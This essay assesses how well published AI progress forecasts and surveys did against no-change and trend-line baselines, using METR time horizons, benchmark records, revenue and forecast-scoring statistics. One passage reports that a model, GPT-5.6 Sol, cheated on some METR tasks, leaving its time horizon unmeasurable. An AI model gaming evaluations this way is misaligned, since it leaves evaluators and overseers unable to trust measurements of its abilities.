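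Epoch AI also corrected the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecast's error. A major update in July 2025 had changed most of OSWorld's tasks, so the starting value and the outcome came from partly different tests.

Only some of the benchmarks had enough history for a trend forecast. RE-Bench and FrontierMath were about a month old when the survey opened. Cybench and OSWorld were slightly older, so we can draw a line from the best score at launch through the best score at the end of 2024 and extend it. On Cybench, the best score had doubled from 17.5% in August. A straight line gives 88% for the end of 2025, and a line in log-odds gives 90%. Both are much closer to the actual 82% than the median forecast of 62%. On OSWorld, the best score had risen from 12.2% in April to 24.5%, which gives 43% with a straight line and 54% in log-odds. The median forecast of 60%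 was more accurate than either. Lines based on two points a few months apart are very unreliable. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, the one-month trend overshot.

Forecasters' written explanations suggest why they did worse on Cybench. According to Epoch AI, some stressed how difficult the benchmark was instead of extrapolating its scores. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a cybersecurity test because these might attract scrutiny.

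### Revenue, risk ratings and confidence

Revenue grew 4.8-fold in 2025. The median forecast easily beat a forecast of no change, but it was still poor, at only about half the actual figure. The survey had given a starting value of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion.

The outdated figure explains only part of the miss. Many respondents assumed that revenue would grow two- or threefold, and even tripling the 2024 year-end figure of $6.4 billion gives just $19.2 billion. The companies' combined revenue had grown faster than that during 2024, from roughly $1.7 billion to $6.4 billion. Repeating that growth rate gives about $24 billion for the end of 2025, which is $6 billion too low, while the median forecast was $14 billion too low. However, this trend forecast relies on a year-end figure that the survey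 didn't provide.

The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings in four categories. The median forecast of an increase was 65% for autonomy, 60% for cybersecurity and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped that category from its framework in April 2025. The median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, which is much better than the 0.81 for a no-change forecast that gave each increase a 10% chance, but slightly worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast for each.

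More than a third of respondents also gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. The answer fell within 87% of the ranges for SWE-bench Verified, 70% for Cybench and 58% for revenue, so many people's revenue forecasts were overconfident as well as too low.

These results are for the median forecast, so they do not show how many individuals beat the no-change baseline. In the persuasion tournament, the median was considerably more accurate than the typical participant. Most survey respondents followed AI closely and expected rapid progress, which helped them in a year when progress was rapid.

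Neither project yet supports giving more weight to the long-range views of people who forecast short-range questions well. In the survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected it later. In the tournament, short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of long-term risks.

### The expert panel on time horizons

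The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel a similar question between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The panel had to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any AI would reach by the end of the year. The following baselines start from the record on 20 April, which was 1.5 hours.

| Forecast | 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| No change | 1.5 hours |
| Public, median | 3 hours |
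| Doubling every seven months | 3.4 hours |
| Experts, median | 3.4 hours |
| Superforecasters, median | 3.5 hours |
| Doubling every four months | 6.4 hours |

The experts' median matched a simple extrapolation of METR's original trend, which had a doubling time of seven months. Perhaps many of them used that trend, or perhaps they started from a faster one and expected progress to slow.

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. That was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and close to the experts' median. A no-change forecast made in the survey's last few days would therefore have been 3.1 hours instead of 1.5.

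That result was still the highest published value in October, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which gives it a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 6.7 hours. METR had not published an 80% horizon for any newer model. GPT-5.6 Sol was difficult to measure because it cheated on some tasks. Its 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and METR considered neither figure reliable.

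If 3.1 hours remains the record, the experts and the seven-month line will both have been very close. But the true figure is probably higher by now. Faisal reports that the best models' 50% horizon had reached about a working week in November. The 80% horizons in Metavert's table are roughly four to ten times shorter than the 50% ones, which suggests an 80% horizon of 4 to 10 hours for a 40-hour week. The four-month line will beat the experts' median if the final figure is above 4.9 hours.

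The panel's longer-range answers are harder to reconcile with a trend. The median expert gave even odds that an AI would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. That is 2.4 doublings from 1.5 hours, so the horizon would reach eight hours in September 2027 if it doubled every seven months, and in February 2027 if it doubled every four. For it to take until 2030, each doubling would have to take at least 18 months. Yet the same panel's median for the end of 2026 implies a doubling time of about seven months. Some experts may have expected a sharp slowdown after 2026, or may have allowed for the time METR would need to build harder tests. But the same mismatch would also appear if people extended a trend for the near question and used a general impression for the distant one. Superforecasters were closer to the trend, with a median of 2028, while the public's median was 2037.

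Other forecasts of time horizons also beat a forecast of no change but were too low. The Manifold prediction market *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* is about the longest 50% horizon. The record was 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. That October, the market's odds put the median at about 10 hours, while a seven-month doubling time would have given about 8 hours and a four-month one about 21. Metavert's table lists 17.4 hours for Mythos Preview. The market had given a 13% chance to the range that includes this figure. The result is very uncertain, and METR had also changed its set of tasks in the meantime.

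If the best 50% horizon is now about 40 hours, Cotra's forecast of 24 hours was about 16 hours too low, compared with about 20 hours for the long-run trend and 35 for a forecast of no change. She was right to expect faster progress than the long-run trend, but a forecast based on a four-month doubling time would have been closer than hers.

### When no change is hard to beat

A record score can't fall, so a no-change forecast is the lowest possible one and is easy to beat when the record rises a lot. Any forecast of progress is closer to the outcome than no change is, as long as it predicts less than twice the actual rise. On Cybench, the record rose by 47 points from 35%, so a forecast of progress would have had to exceed 129% to do worse than no change. Scores can't exceed 100%, so every forecaster who predicted progress on Cybench was certain to beat no change. The same was true on OSWorld.

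On SWE-bench Verified, the record rose 9.2 points from its later starting value, so a forecast had to be below 90.1% to beat a prediction of no change. The median forecast of 88% only just did. That baseline is therefore hard to beat when a score may rise slowly, for example because the benchmark is nearly saturated or researchers are stuck, as they were with the image classifiers in Steinhardt's contest. When scores are rising quickly and have plenty of room left, extrapolating the trend is the better baseline.

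Public opinion is different because it can move in either direction. Concern about technology rose slightly in 2025, but it could just as easily have fallen, and people can name many other issues as the country's most important problem. Some respondents expected job losses and worries about AI safety to push concern up sharply. Their predictions depended on AI improving and on people noticing, caring and ranking AI above inflation or immigration.

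Predicting no change is also a strong baseline for specific events, such as a particular company collapsing within a year, because most such events don't happen. The State of AI Report, an annual review that makes predictions for the coming year, accepts that this applies to its own predictions but argues that predicting nothing unusual "would score well and say nothing". Of 59 predictions in its 2018 to 2024 editions, 31 came true, 8 partly came true and 20 failed.

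If each of the 59 predictions was that something would happen, a person following that rule would have rejected them all and been right 20 times, or 28 times if partial successes count as failures. The report did slightly better, with 31. On its ten predictions from 2025, the report did worse than the rule, with 2 successes, 5 partial successes and 3 failures. The no-change rule did only moderately well on the older predictions because the report predicted events that seemed likely. The rule would be much harder to beat on randomly chosen events. Counting hits also gives a 55% hunch the same weight as a near-certainty, so a better test would need a probability for each event.

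The length of the forecast also matters. Even a fast-rising measure stays flat between releases. The published record for the 80% time horizon did not change between early May and early October 2026, so "no change" would have been a very good forecast of that record a month ahead, even though models were improving quickly.

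## Have published models and scenarios of AI progress beaten a straight line?

Published models and scenarios show how forecasters reached their numbers, which survey answers rarely do. We can therefore check whether the extra reasoning beat a straight line that anyone could have drawn on the day of publication. Three sets of forecasts now have enough outcomes for a comparison: the scenario *AI 2027* from April 2025, a statistical model of AI agents from February 2025, and Cotra's forecasts for 2026.

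### AI 2027's accelerating curve

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) sets out the model behind the scenario's dates. The model forecasts when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

The simpler of their two methods extrapolates METR's time horizon. It starts from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's long-run figure of seven months and a recent one of 3.5. The doubling time can then stay the same (exponential growth), shrink by 10% with each doubling (superexponential) or grow by 10% with each doubling (subexponential). Lifland gave these three paths probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%, and Jurkovic gave them 50%, 40% and 10%.

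On the superexponential path, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second about 4 and the third about 3.6. In general:

months needed for n doublings = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n)

However large n gets, the total never exceeds 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028. Lifland and Jurkovic took this path seriously because doublings had already sped up since 2024, and because going from one-month to two-month tasks may take less new skill than going from one-day to two-day tasks. In the full simulation, progress also speeds up as AI starts to help with AI research.

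In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a critique of the model, objecting in part that the accelerating curve reaches infinity at about the same time almost regardless of what AI can do today. We can check this with the formula, using Lifland's central estimate that a superhuman coder needs a horizon of ten working years. The curve takes 37 months to reach that horizon from a starting point of 15 minutes, and would take 41 months from 15 seconds. On the exponential path, starting from 15 seconds instead of 15 minutes adds more than two years.

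Titotal also objected that there was little evidence for this curve. Several curves fit METR's past data about equally well but give very different forecasts, so choosing between them is mostly intuition. A graph that the scenario team had shared also did not match their model.

Lifland agreed that the graph was wrong and that so many hand-set numbers are a reason to distrust the forecast. He still argued that METR's data gave the model real support and that nobody can forecast general AI by extrapolation alone. An infinite horizon also makes some sense, because an AI that could do every task people can do, however long, would have no upper limit on task length. But this doesn't tell us when the limit disappears, and that date depends largely on the 10%.

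Lifland's May 2025 revision moved this method's median date from 2027 to 2029. In December 2025 the page gained a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". It also gained a note about a coding error in the second method, which estimates when AI will saturate RE-Bench and then adds the time needed to cross the remaining gaps to real work. The error had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research in the meantime, and it changed that model's median by about nine months.

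### Did a plain exponential do better?

The table starts every forecast from 15 minutes in mid-March 2025 and compares it with the longest 80% horizon that METR had published by each date. The accelerating curve here leaves out the simulation's extra speed-up from AI research. All figures are in minutes.

| Date | Measured | No change | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4.5 months | Accelerating curve |
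|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 25 | 15 | 24 | 31 | 31 |
| 20 April 2026 | 90 | 15 | 55 | 114 | 146 |
| 8 May 2026 | 186 | 15 | 59 | 125 | 166 |

METR's original seven-month trend almost exactly matched the first measurement, which was for GPT-5, as reported in tdo's thread. The accelerating curve had not yet diverged from the exponential with the same starting pace. By April 2026, that exponential was closest. Less than three weeks later, the accelerating curve was closest to METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview. The confidence interval for that result, 96 to 402 minutes, contains both of the faster forecasts but not the seven-month trend's. METR had also changed its set of tasks since the first measurement.

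The graph that titotal criticised did much worse. According to a comment in the same thread, its accelerating line reached four hours at the end of 2025. The record was 1.5 hours the following April, so it was between 25 and 90 minutes at the end of 2025. The seven-month line gave 38 minutes for that date and the 4.5-month line gave 65. Both were closer than four hours to any value in that range.

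The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions in early 2026 and found that progress on time horizons was 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken graph, but 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the April 2025 model, one in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. The close match to that trajectory is little evidence of acceleration, because an accelerating curve and an exponential are hard to tell apart in their first year.

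The end of 2026 is a harder test. The same central trajectory reaches an 80% horizon of about 120 hours (three working weeks) by then. The 4.5-month exponential reaches 7 hours, and the accelerating curve without the research speed-up reaches 18 hours. If METR's November results imply an 80% horizon of 4 to 10 hours, the plain exponential is much closer than either of the others.

A different estimate supports acceleration. Naam converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons and got 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September, also at 80%. That is above the accelerating curve but far below three working weeks. Naam contrasts this with an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes for OpenAI's research work. That is shorter than the 15 minutes at which the scenario's model started on METR's tasks, so we may learn little about one set of tasks from a forecast on another.

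### Grading the rest of the scenario

The AI Futures Project put overall progress in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging the predictions by category gives 58–66%, while taking all 15 individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group preferred averaging by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute.

We can turn a pace into a rough skill score. If the actual change was r times the predicted change, the scenario's error is |1 − r| of the predicted change, and the no-change forecast's error is r:

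skill score against no change = 1 − |1 − r|/r

At 65%, the skill score is 0.46, so the scenario beat the no-change baseline overall. The formula is exact only if the predicted path is straight.

A trend is harder to beat. With actual change at 65% of what the scenario predicted, any line that predicted between 30% and 100% of the scenario's change would have been more accurate. A trend drawn in April 2025 could have fallen in that range on many of the measures. The AI Futures Project did not calculate such a trend, so we have to look at individual predictions.

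*AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the record reached 74.5% in August. How the scenario compares with a straight line depends entirely on the starting value. The *AI 2027* team used 72%, but a commenter in tdo's thread puts the record at about 64% when the scenario came out. The trend forecasts below assume that the record would rise as much over the next five months as it had since November 2024, when it was 55%.

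| Starting value | No-change error | Trend forecast | Trend error | Scenario's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | 2.5 | 89% | 14.5 | 10.5 |
| 64% | 10.5 | 73% | 1.5 | 10.5 |

The scenario is not the most accurate forecast from either starting point. From 72%, a forecast of no change is the most accurate by a wide margin, followed by the scenario and then the trend. From 64%, the trend is the most accurate by a wide margin, and the scenario ties with no change.

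It did much better on revenue, predicting $18 billion a year for OpenAI by the end of 2025 against an actual $20 billion or so. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had only $6.4 billion in annual revenue at the end of 2024, so a no-change forecast for OpenAI would have been at least $13.6 billion too low. A trend forecast might have done as well as the scenario. The three companies' combined revenue grew 3.8-fold in 2024, and if OpenAI's revenue was between $4.8 billion and $5.8 billion at the end of that year, repeating that growth would have given a forecast within about $2 billion of the outcome.

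OpenAI's valuation shows how much the target date can matter. *AI 2027* projected that the leading company would reach $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out and reached $500 billion that October. A no-change forecast was therefore more accurate in June, but the scenario's figure was exactly right by October.

The scenario's prediction that AI would make AI software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026 has moved from behind schedule to roughly on schedule. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project judged it behind pace, partly because a METR trial had found that experienced programmers took longer when allowed to use AI tools. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) then estimated that the rate of progress was about twice what it had been. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating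 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, calls this several months ahead of the scenario.

That comparison is loose because METR's figure covers the whole acceleration in capabilities relative to the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. AI's help with research probably accounts for more than half of that acceleration, but not necessarily all of it, so AI's contribution could be well below 1.9. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. Even so, a forecast that AI would not speed up research at all now looks clearly worse than the scenario's forecast.

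### A statistical model of agents' scores

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) took a more formal approach in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They compared six ways of predicting the best score on a benchmark. Two are one-step methods, which fit an S-curve directly to either the release date or the training compute:

score = σ(a × input + b)

The version that uses release dates is the log-odds trend line, a naive baseline. The other four methods add a step. They first use a straight line to predict a model's general ability from its release date or compute, and then use an S-curve to convert ability into a benchmark score:

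ability = c × input + d

score = σ(e × ability + f)

They measured ability in two ways. One was a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. The other was PC-1, the single number that best summarises a model's scores on several other benchmarks. The extra step reduces the effect of chance on the fit, because the second equation can use data from all models instead of just the few record-setters.

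The backtest sorted 38 models by release date into four groups and predicted each later group from the ones before it. The table gives the typical error (root mean square), in percentage points, for the leading models on six benchmarks.

| Method | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Two steps, through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Two steps, through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

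The best method has a skill score of 0.34 against the one-step line in release date, and the Elo version with release dates has 0.24. The extra step therefore helped, except when it went from compute to Elo. But some test windows were only two months long and contained very few leading models, so the backtest is weak evidence about forecasts a year ahead. It also didn't include a no-change forecast.

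Pimpale and colleagues used release dates and Elo for their real forecasts because companies no longer publish training compute and many models lack the scores needed for PC-1. They made separate forecasts for "low elicitation", meaning a simple set of tools, and "high elicitation", meaning the best tools and prompts anyone had found. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with their simple tools and 62% with the best public ones.

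Only the high-elicitation forecasts are comparable with record scores. RE-Bench had one forecast, based on tests in which METR made little effort to get the models' best performance. The table compares the forecasts for January 2026 with the records at the end of 2025. The trend column extends the rise in log-odds over the last months of 2024.

| Benchmark | No change | Trend | Pimpale and colleagues | Actual |
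|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 62% | 98% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 90% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | – | 0.73 | 1.13 |

The model beat the no-change baseline on all three benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, it would still have done so if the baseline had started from o3's announced score of 71.7%, but its skill score would have been 0.34 instead of 0.68. The model also beat the trend line on SWE-bench Verified, though that trend covered only one month, which made it easy to beat. It lost to the trend line on Cybench, where its error was twice that of a line through two points.

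The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was also well timed. Its central estimate was that the record would reach 90% around March 2026, and it did so in the first half of that year. On RE-Bench, the central estimate was that AI would match the human expert's reference solution in December 2026, but AI did so at least a year earlier. Lifland and Jurkovic had suggested in April 2025 that the data behind this forecast made it too conservative.

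Pimpale and colleagues had given a reason to expect such errors. They fitted nearly all their forecasts to models from before reasoning models became common, and they warned that progress might now be faster, but they didn't adjust their forecasts for this. An upward adjustment would have made the forecasts more accurate on Cybench and RE-Bench and less accurate on SWE-bench Verified.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

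Cotra wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had overestimated 2025 progress on almost every benchmark in the survey but underestimated AI company revenue, predicting $17 billion when the actual figure was about $30.5 billion. Her forecasts for 2026, made that January, stayed close to existing trends.

Cotra's median for the longest 50% time horizon was 24 hours, compared with just under 20 hours from the long-run trend. For the Epoch Capabilities Index, she extended the trend without adjusting it. The record was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, which gives her median of 169 by the end of December. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, so both Cotra and the trend are 5 points too low so far, though part of the gap may come from Epoch AI's changes to the scale.

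Her revenue forecast was $110 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined, based on December's revenue multiplied by 12. That is 3.6 times the $30.5 billion she started from, though she describes it as roughly a fivefold increase. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold in 2025, and the same growth again would give about $145 billion. Her forecast will beat that trend only if the final figure is below about $128 billion.

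The time horizon was the first of these forecasts to look too low. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, already half of Cotra's median forecast for December. METR's tasks included 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. In March, again on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra raised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours.

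Cotra also suggested why growth might accelerate. Several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, but they can often divide a month-long project into separate pieces. An AI that can reliably do two-week tasks might therefore handle much longer projects by dividing them among copies of itself. This resembles Lifland and Jurkovic's argument for the superexponential path, although Cotra expected such division to work only in part.

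The best horizon reached about 40 hours in November, so her March guess is currently at least 60 hours too high. A no-change forecast made in March would have been 12 hours, which is 28 too low. Her revision is therefore doing worse than no change when the error is measured in hours, but better when it is measured as a ratio, because 100 is 2.5 times the latest value and 12 is less than a third of it. A line from Opus 4.6 that doubles every four months gives 78 hours for the end of December. One that doubles every seven months, which keeps the old growth rate and updates only the starting point, gives 35 hours and has so far been very close.

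These horizons are all imprecise. According to its January notes, METR had measured human completion times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it used estimates for the rest. In March, METR (2026) described a correction to its statistical model that lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler calculates that if the human times were all too long or all too short by the typical difference between people, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, which is more than the gap between 24 hours and 40.

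### The size of the adjustment

Each of these forecasts can be read as a trend line plus an adjustment based on intuition or a more elaborate model. An adjustment improves on the line if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice as large as it needed to be. The table uses the 64% starting value for *AI 2027* on SWE-bench Verified and METR's seven-month trend for the scenario's accelerating curve.

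| Forecast | Line | Published forecast | Outcome | Adjustment made | Adjustment needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, SWE-bench Verified | 73% | 85% | 74.5% | +12 | +1.5 |
| *AI 2027* curve, 80% horizon, May 2026 | 59 min | 166 min | 186 min | +107 | +127 |
| Pimpale and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | 98% | 87% | 80.9% | −11 | −17 |
| Pimpale and colleagues, Cybench | 90% | 66% | 82% | −24 | −8 |
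| Cotra, 50% horizon, end of 2026 | 20 h | 24 h | 40 h so far | +4 | +20 |
| Cotra, capabilities index | 169 | 169 | 174 so far | 0 | +5 |

All five adjustments went in the right direction, but two were so large that the plain line would have been more accurate, and Cotra's covered only a fifth of the gap. Halving every adjustment would have left four of the five forecasts better than the line instead of three, because a halved adjustment still helps if the original was less than four times the right size. But the three forecasts that did beat the line would have been less accurate.

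The perfect record on direction is less impressive than it looks, because it depends on which line we choose. The accelerating curve raised the forecast relative to the 4.5-month exponential in April 2026, when it should have lowered it. Arguments for sudden jumps have also failed. ryan_greenblatt saw reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by August, but GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes.

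## What makes a test against a baseline fair?

Several of the comparisons so far reversed when the line, the starting value or the measure changed. Anyone who wants a forecast to look good can choose the ones that favor it, and a careful analyst can do the same without noticing.

### Choosing before the outcome

In January 2026, METR's data gave a different doubling time for each starting year. The table extends each trend to 20 November 2026, starting from METR's revised 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, which was 5 hours 20 minutes. On that date, the best models' horizon was about 40 hours. Suppose an analyst had forecast 55 hours, which is about 15 hours too high.

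| Trend starts in | Doubling time | Forecast | Error | Analyst's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours | 21 | Wins |
| 2023 | 131 days | 36 hours | 4 | Loses |
| 2024 | 89 days | 90 hours | 50 | Wins |

Anyone could have drawn all three lines in January, and there are reasonable arguments for each. Someone who chooses the starting year in November, when the results are known, can therefore decide whether the forecast beats the baseline.

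The best way to make the test fair is to publish the baseline's rule, the questions and the scoring method before the outcomes are known. Otherwise, a forecaster could drop the questions they did badly on. A backtest can't fully meet this standard, because the analyst already knows what happened. The next best thing is to run every reasonable version of the baseline and report all the results.

The baseline should also use only figures published by the forecast date. METR published its first result for Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025, 25 days after the model's release, and raised it by 11% in January. A baseline for a forecast made on the release date couldn't have started from either figure.

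### Comparing a range with a range

If the baseline is a single number, a forecaster can beat it just by giving a range. For example, Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 60% chance of between 15 and 40, while the long-run trend gave about 20. Suppose the final figure is 40 hours. We can fit a bell curve to her range and apply the continuous ranked probability score to the logarithm of the hours.

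| Comparison | Cotra's skill score |
|---|---|
| Her median against the trend's single number | 0.26 |
| Her range against the trend's single number | 0.56 |
| Her range against an equally wide range around the trend | 0.29 |

About half of the 0.56 comes from comparing a range with a bare number.

The baseline's range also has to allow for error in the starting value, which can be large. METR's original time horizon estimate for Opus 4.5, for example, had a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes (METR, 2026). A baseline with too narrow a range is too easy to beat, so a backtest should check that the baseline's 80% ranges contain about 80% of the outcomes.

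### Ten questions that count as three

Questions about AI move together because the same few models set most of the records. When Claude Fable 5.2 came out, it raised the records on the Epoch Capabilities Index and the Remote Labor Index on the same day. Ten such questions therefore provide less evidence than ten unrelated ones. If n questions all have the same correlation ρ with one another, then:

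effective number of questions = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the margins by which the forecast beats or loses to the baseline on ten questions have a correlation of 0.3 with each other, the effective number of independent questions is 10/3.7, or about 2.7.

| Correlation | 5 questions | 10 questions | 50 questions | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 50 | None |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 10 |
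| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Adding more benchmarks from the same year hardly helps. Questions from other years, or about things that don't depend on the latest models, help much more.

We can't estimate the correlation between questions from one year of results. If progress is unexpectedly fast, everyone who forecast fast progress does well on most questions at once, which looks like skill. Until there are results from many years, the analyst has to assume a correlation and show how the conclusion changes with other values.

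### Could the win be luck?

Economists often answer this with a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. For each question or period, let d be the baseline's error minus the forecast's error. Then:

test statistic = mean of d ÷ standard error of that mean

If the two forecasts are equally accurate, the test statistic falls outside −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time in large samples. The test works with any measure of error. When forecasts overlap in time, the standard error has to account for the overlap. For example, two six-month forecasts made a month apart share five months of events.

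We can try the test on the 2024–25 survey, using the four benchmarks scored in percentages. The median forecast beat the no-change baseline by 2.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, 27 on Cybench, 35.5 on OSWorld and 16 on FrontierMath. The mean margin is 20.2 points and its standard error is 7.2, so the test statistic is 2.8.

With only four questions, the statistic must exceed about 3.2 to be significant, not the usual 1.96. The calculation also treats the questions as independent. If their correlation is 0.3, the standard error rises to 11.9 and the statistic falls to 1.7. The test therefore can't rule out luck, even though the forecasters won on all four benchmarks.

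The test has little power here, meaning it will usually miss a real advantage. Suppose a forecaster's true average advantage is half the standard deviation of d. Using the 1.96 threshold, we would detect it about 35% of the time with ten independent questions, and only about 13% of the time with ten questions that have a correlation of 0.3. To detect it 80% of the time, we would need about 31 independent questions, or about twelve years of ten correlated questions a year.

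A result that isn't statistically significant is not evidence that a forecast is no better than the baseline. Reporting the size of the forecast's advantage with a confidence interval is more useful, even if the interval is very wide.

### Keeping the measure the same

A test also fails if the baseline and the outcome come from different measures. Costa audited the public record up to 12 August 2026 for 62 AI systems that he chose for the audit and does not present as a complete list. Only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a 50% time horizon from METR.

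The missing data differ between open-weight and closed models. All 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had a compute estimate, but none had a time horizon. Of the 27 closed models, 19 had no compute estimate, including every one released in 2026. A forecast of time horizons from compute therefore relies on seven closed models, all released before 2026.

Costa also compared the time horizons of seven models that METR had tested on both the old and new versions of its task suite. On a logarithmic scale, the line relating the new horizons to the old ones had a slope of 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390). If the slope were 1, the new version would multiply every horizon by the same factor and would not change the growth rate. At 1.206, a doubling on the old version corresponds to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, and three doublings to a 12-fold increase instead of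 8-fold. A forecast that correctly predicted three doublings on the old tasks would look about a third too low on the new ones.

When METR switched to a new suite of tasks, its time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The testing software also affects the estimates. When METR reran its old tasks on a different platform, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes and o3's fell from 94 to 78, though METR considers this a small part of the overall change.

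Seven models are weak evidence for the exact slope. Leaving out one model at a time gives slopes from 1.13 to 1.28, and Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would take about 31 models tested on both versions. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. Evaluators could make future links more reliable by running a fixed set of weak and strong models on every new version. Open-weight models suit this best because no company can withdraw them.

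Even with a perfect link, most of the evidence would come from METR, which produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's audit. To measure this concentration, Costa squares each source's share, adds the squares and divides 1 by the total. The result is equivalent to having 1.85 equally large sources. If METR's tasks are unusual in some way, that affects most of the evidence.

### Above 16 hours

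When a model succeeds at most of METR's longest tasks, there are few failures from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%, so the estimate depends on a handful of tasks. METR noted in January that its new suite had relatively few tasks the latest models couldn't do, and in May it warned about measurements above 16 hours.

The published record can stay unchanged while models improve, partly because METR publishes a result for a public model only once it has an estimate "we can stand behind". METR tells readers not to treat its page as a complete record of the most capable models. The page listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the models without a published horizon.

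METR's November update extends the range but changes the measure again. A forecaster can avoid the change in measure by grouping all results above 16 hours together. Cotra's bell curve gave a 76% chance of passing 16 hours by the end of 2026, compared with 65% for an equally wide range around the trend. The best models did pass 16 hours, so the Brier scores are 0.06 and 0.12. This method can't distinguish 20 hours from 60, but METR's old tasks couldn't reliably do so either.

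### Warnings that are usually wrong

A baseline can't predict a turning point because it is based on the assumption that the past will continue. People who warn of turning points will usually be wrong, so requiring them to beat the baseline might discourage them from speaking up, even though one correct warning can be worth more than many years of ordinary accuracy.

Suppose a sudden change happens in one year out of 20 and does damage of 100, which precautions costing 3 would prevent. An analyst warns of a change in five of the 20 years, including the year it happens. Taking precautions after every warning costs 15 in total and prevents the damage of 100. But the analyst is right in only 16 of the years, while someone who never expects a change is right in 19.

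This is a good argument against counting correct forecasts, which was also the problem with how Finley's tornado warnings were judged, but it is a weaker argument against baselines. If the analyst had given the change a 20% chance in each of the five years and 0% in the others, the average Brier score would be 0.040, better than the no-change forecast's 0.050 and the 0.048 from giving the base rate of 5% every year. Claiming certainty each time would have scored 0.200. A person who warns of turning points can therefore beat a baseline by giving honest probabilities, though with only one real change in 20 years it would be hard to tell judgement from luck.

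Turning points also surprise people who study them closely. Lifland and colleagues had long modelled how AI could speed up its own development, but they still called November's news of faster progress at Anthropic "very unexpected". A model of why a trend might break is useful, but its author may not see the break coming.

### Abilities nobody measures yet

A more basic limit of extrapolation is that it needs an existing trend. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) reprints a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could do at the time. The table doesn't mention programming, mathematics, image generation, reading comprehension or answering questions. Someone extrapolating in 2016 would have had no trend to extend for any of the abilities that mattered most nine years later.

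Erdil expects most of AI's future economic value to come from tasks it can't yet do, so he thinks forecasts based on current abilities will be much too low. One of the forecasts he criticizes is the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu started from the 20% or so of work, measured by wages, that language models could affect, and assumed that automating 23% of it, or less than 5% of all work, would be worth the cost. Erdil considers this reasonable for a technology that is just a better language model, but not for whatever AI becomes in ten years.

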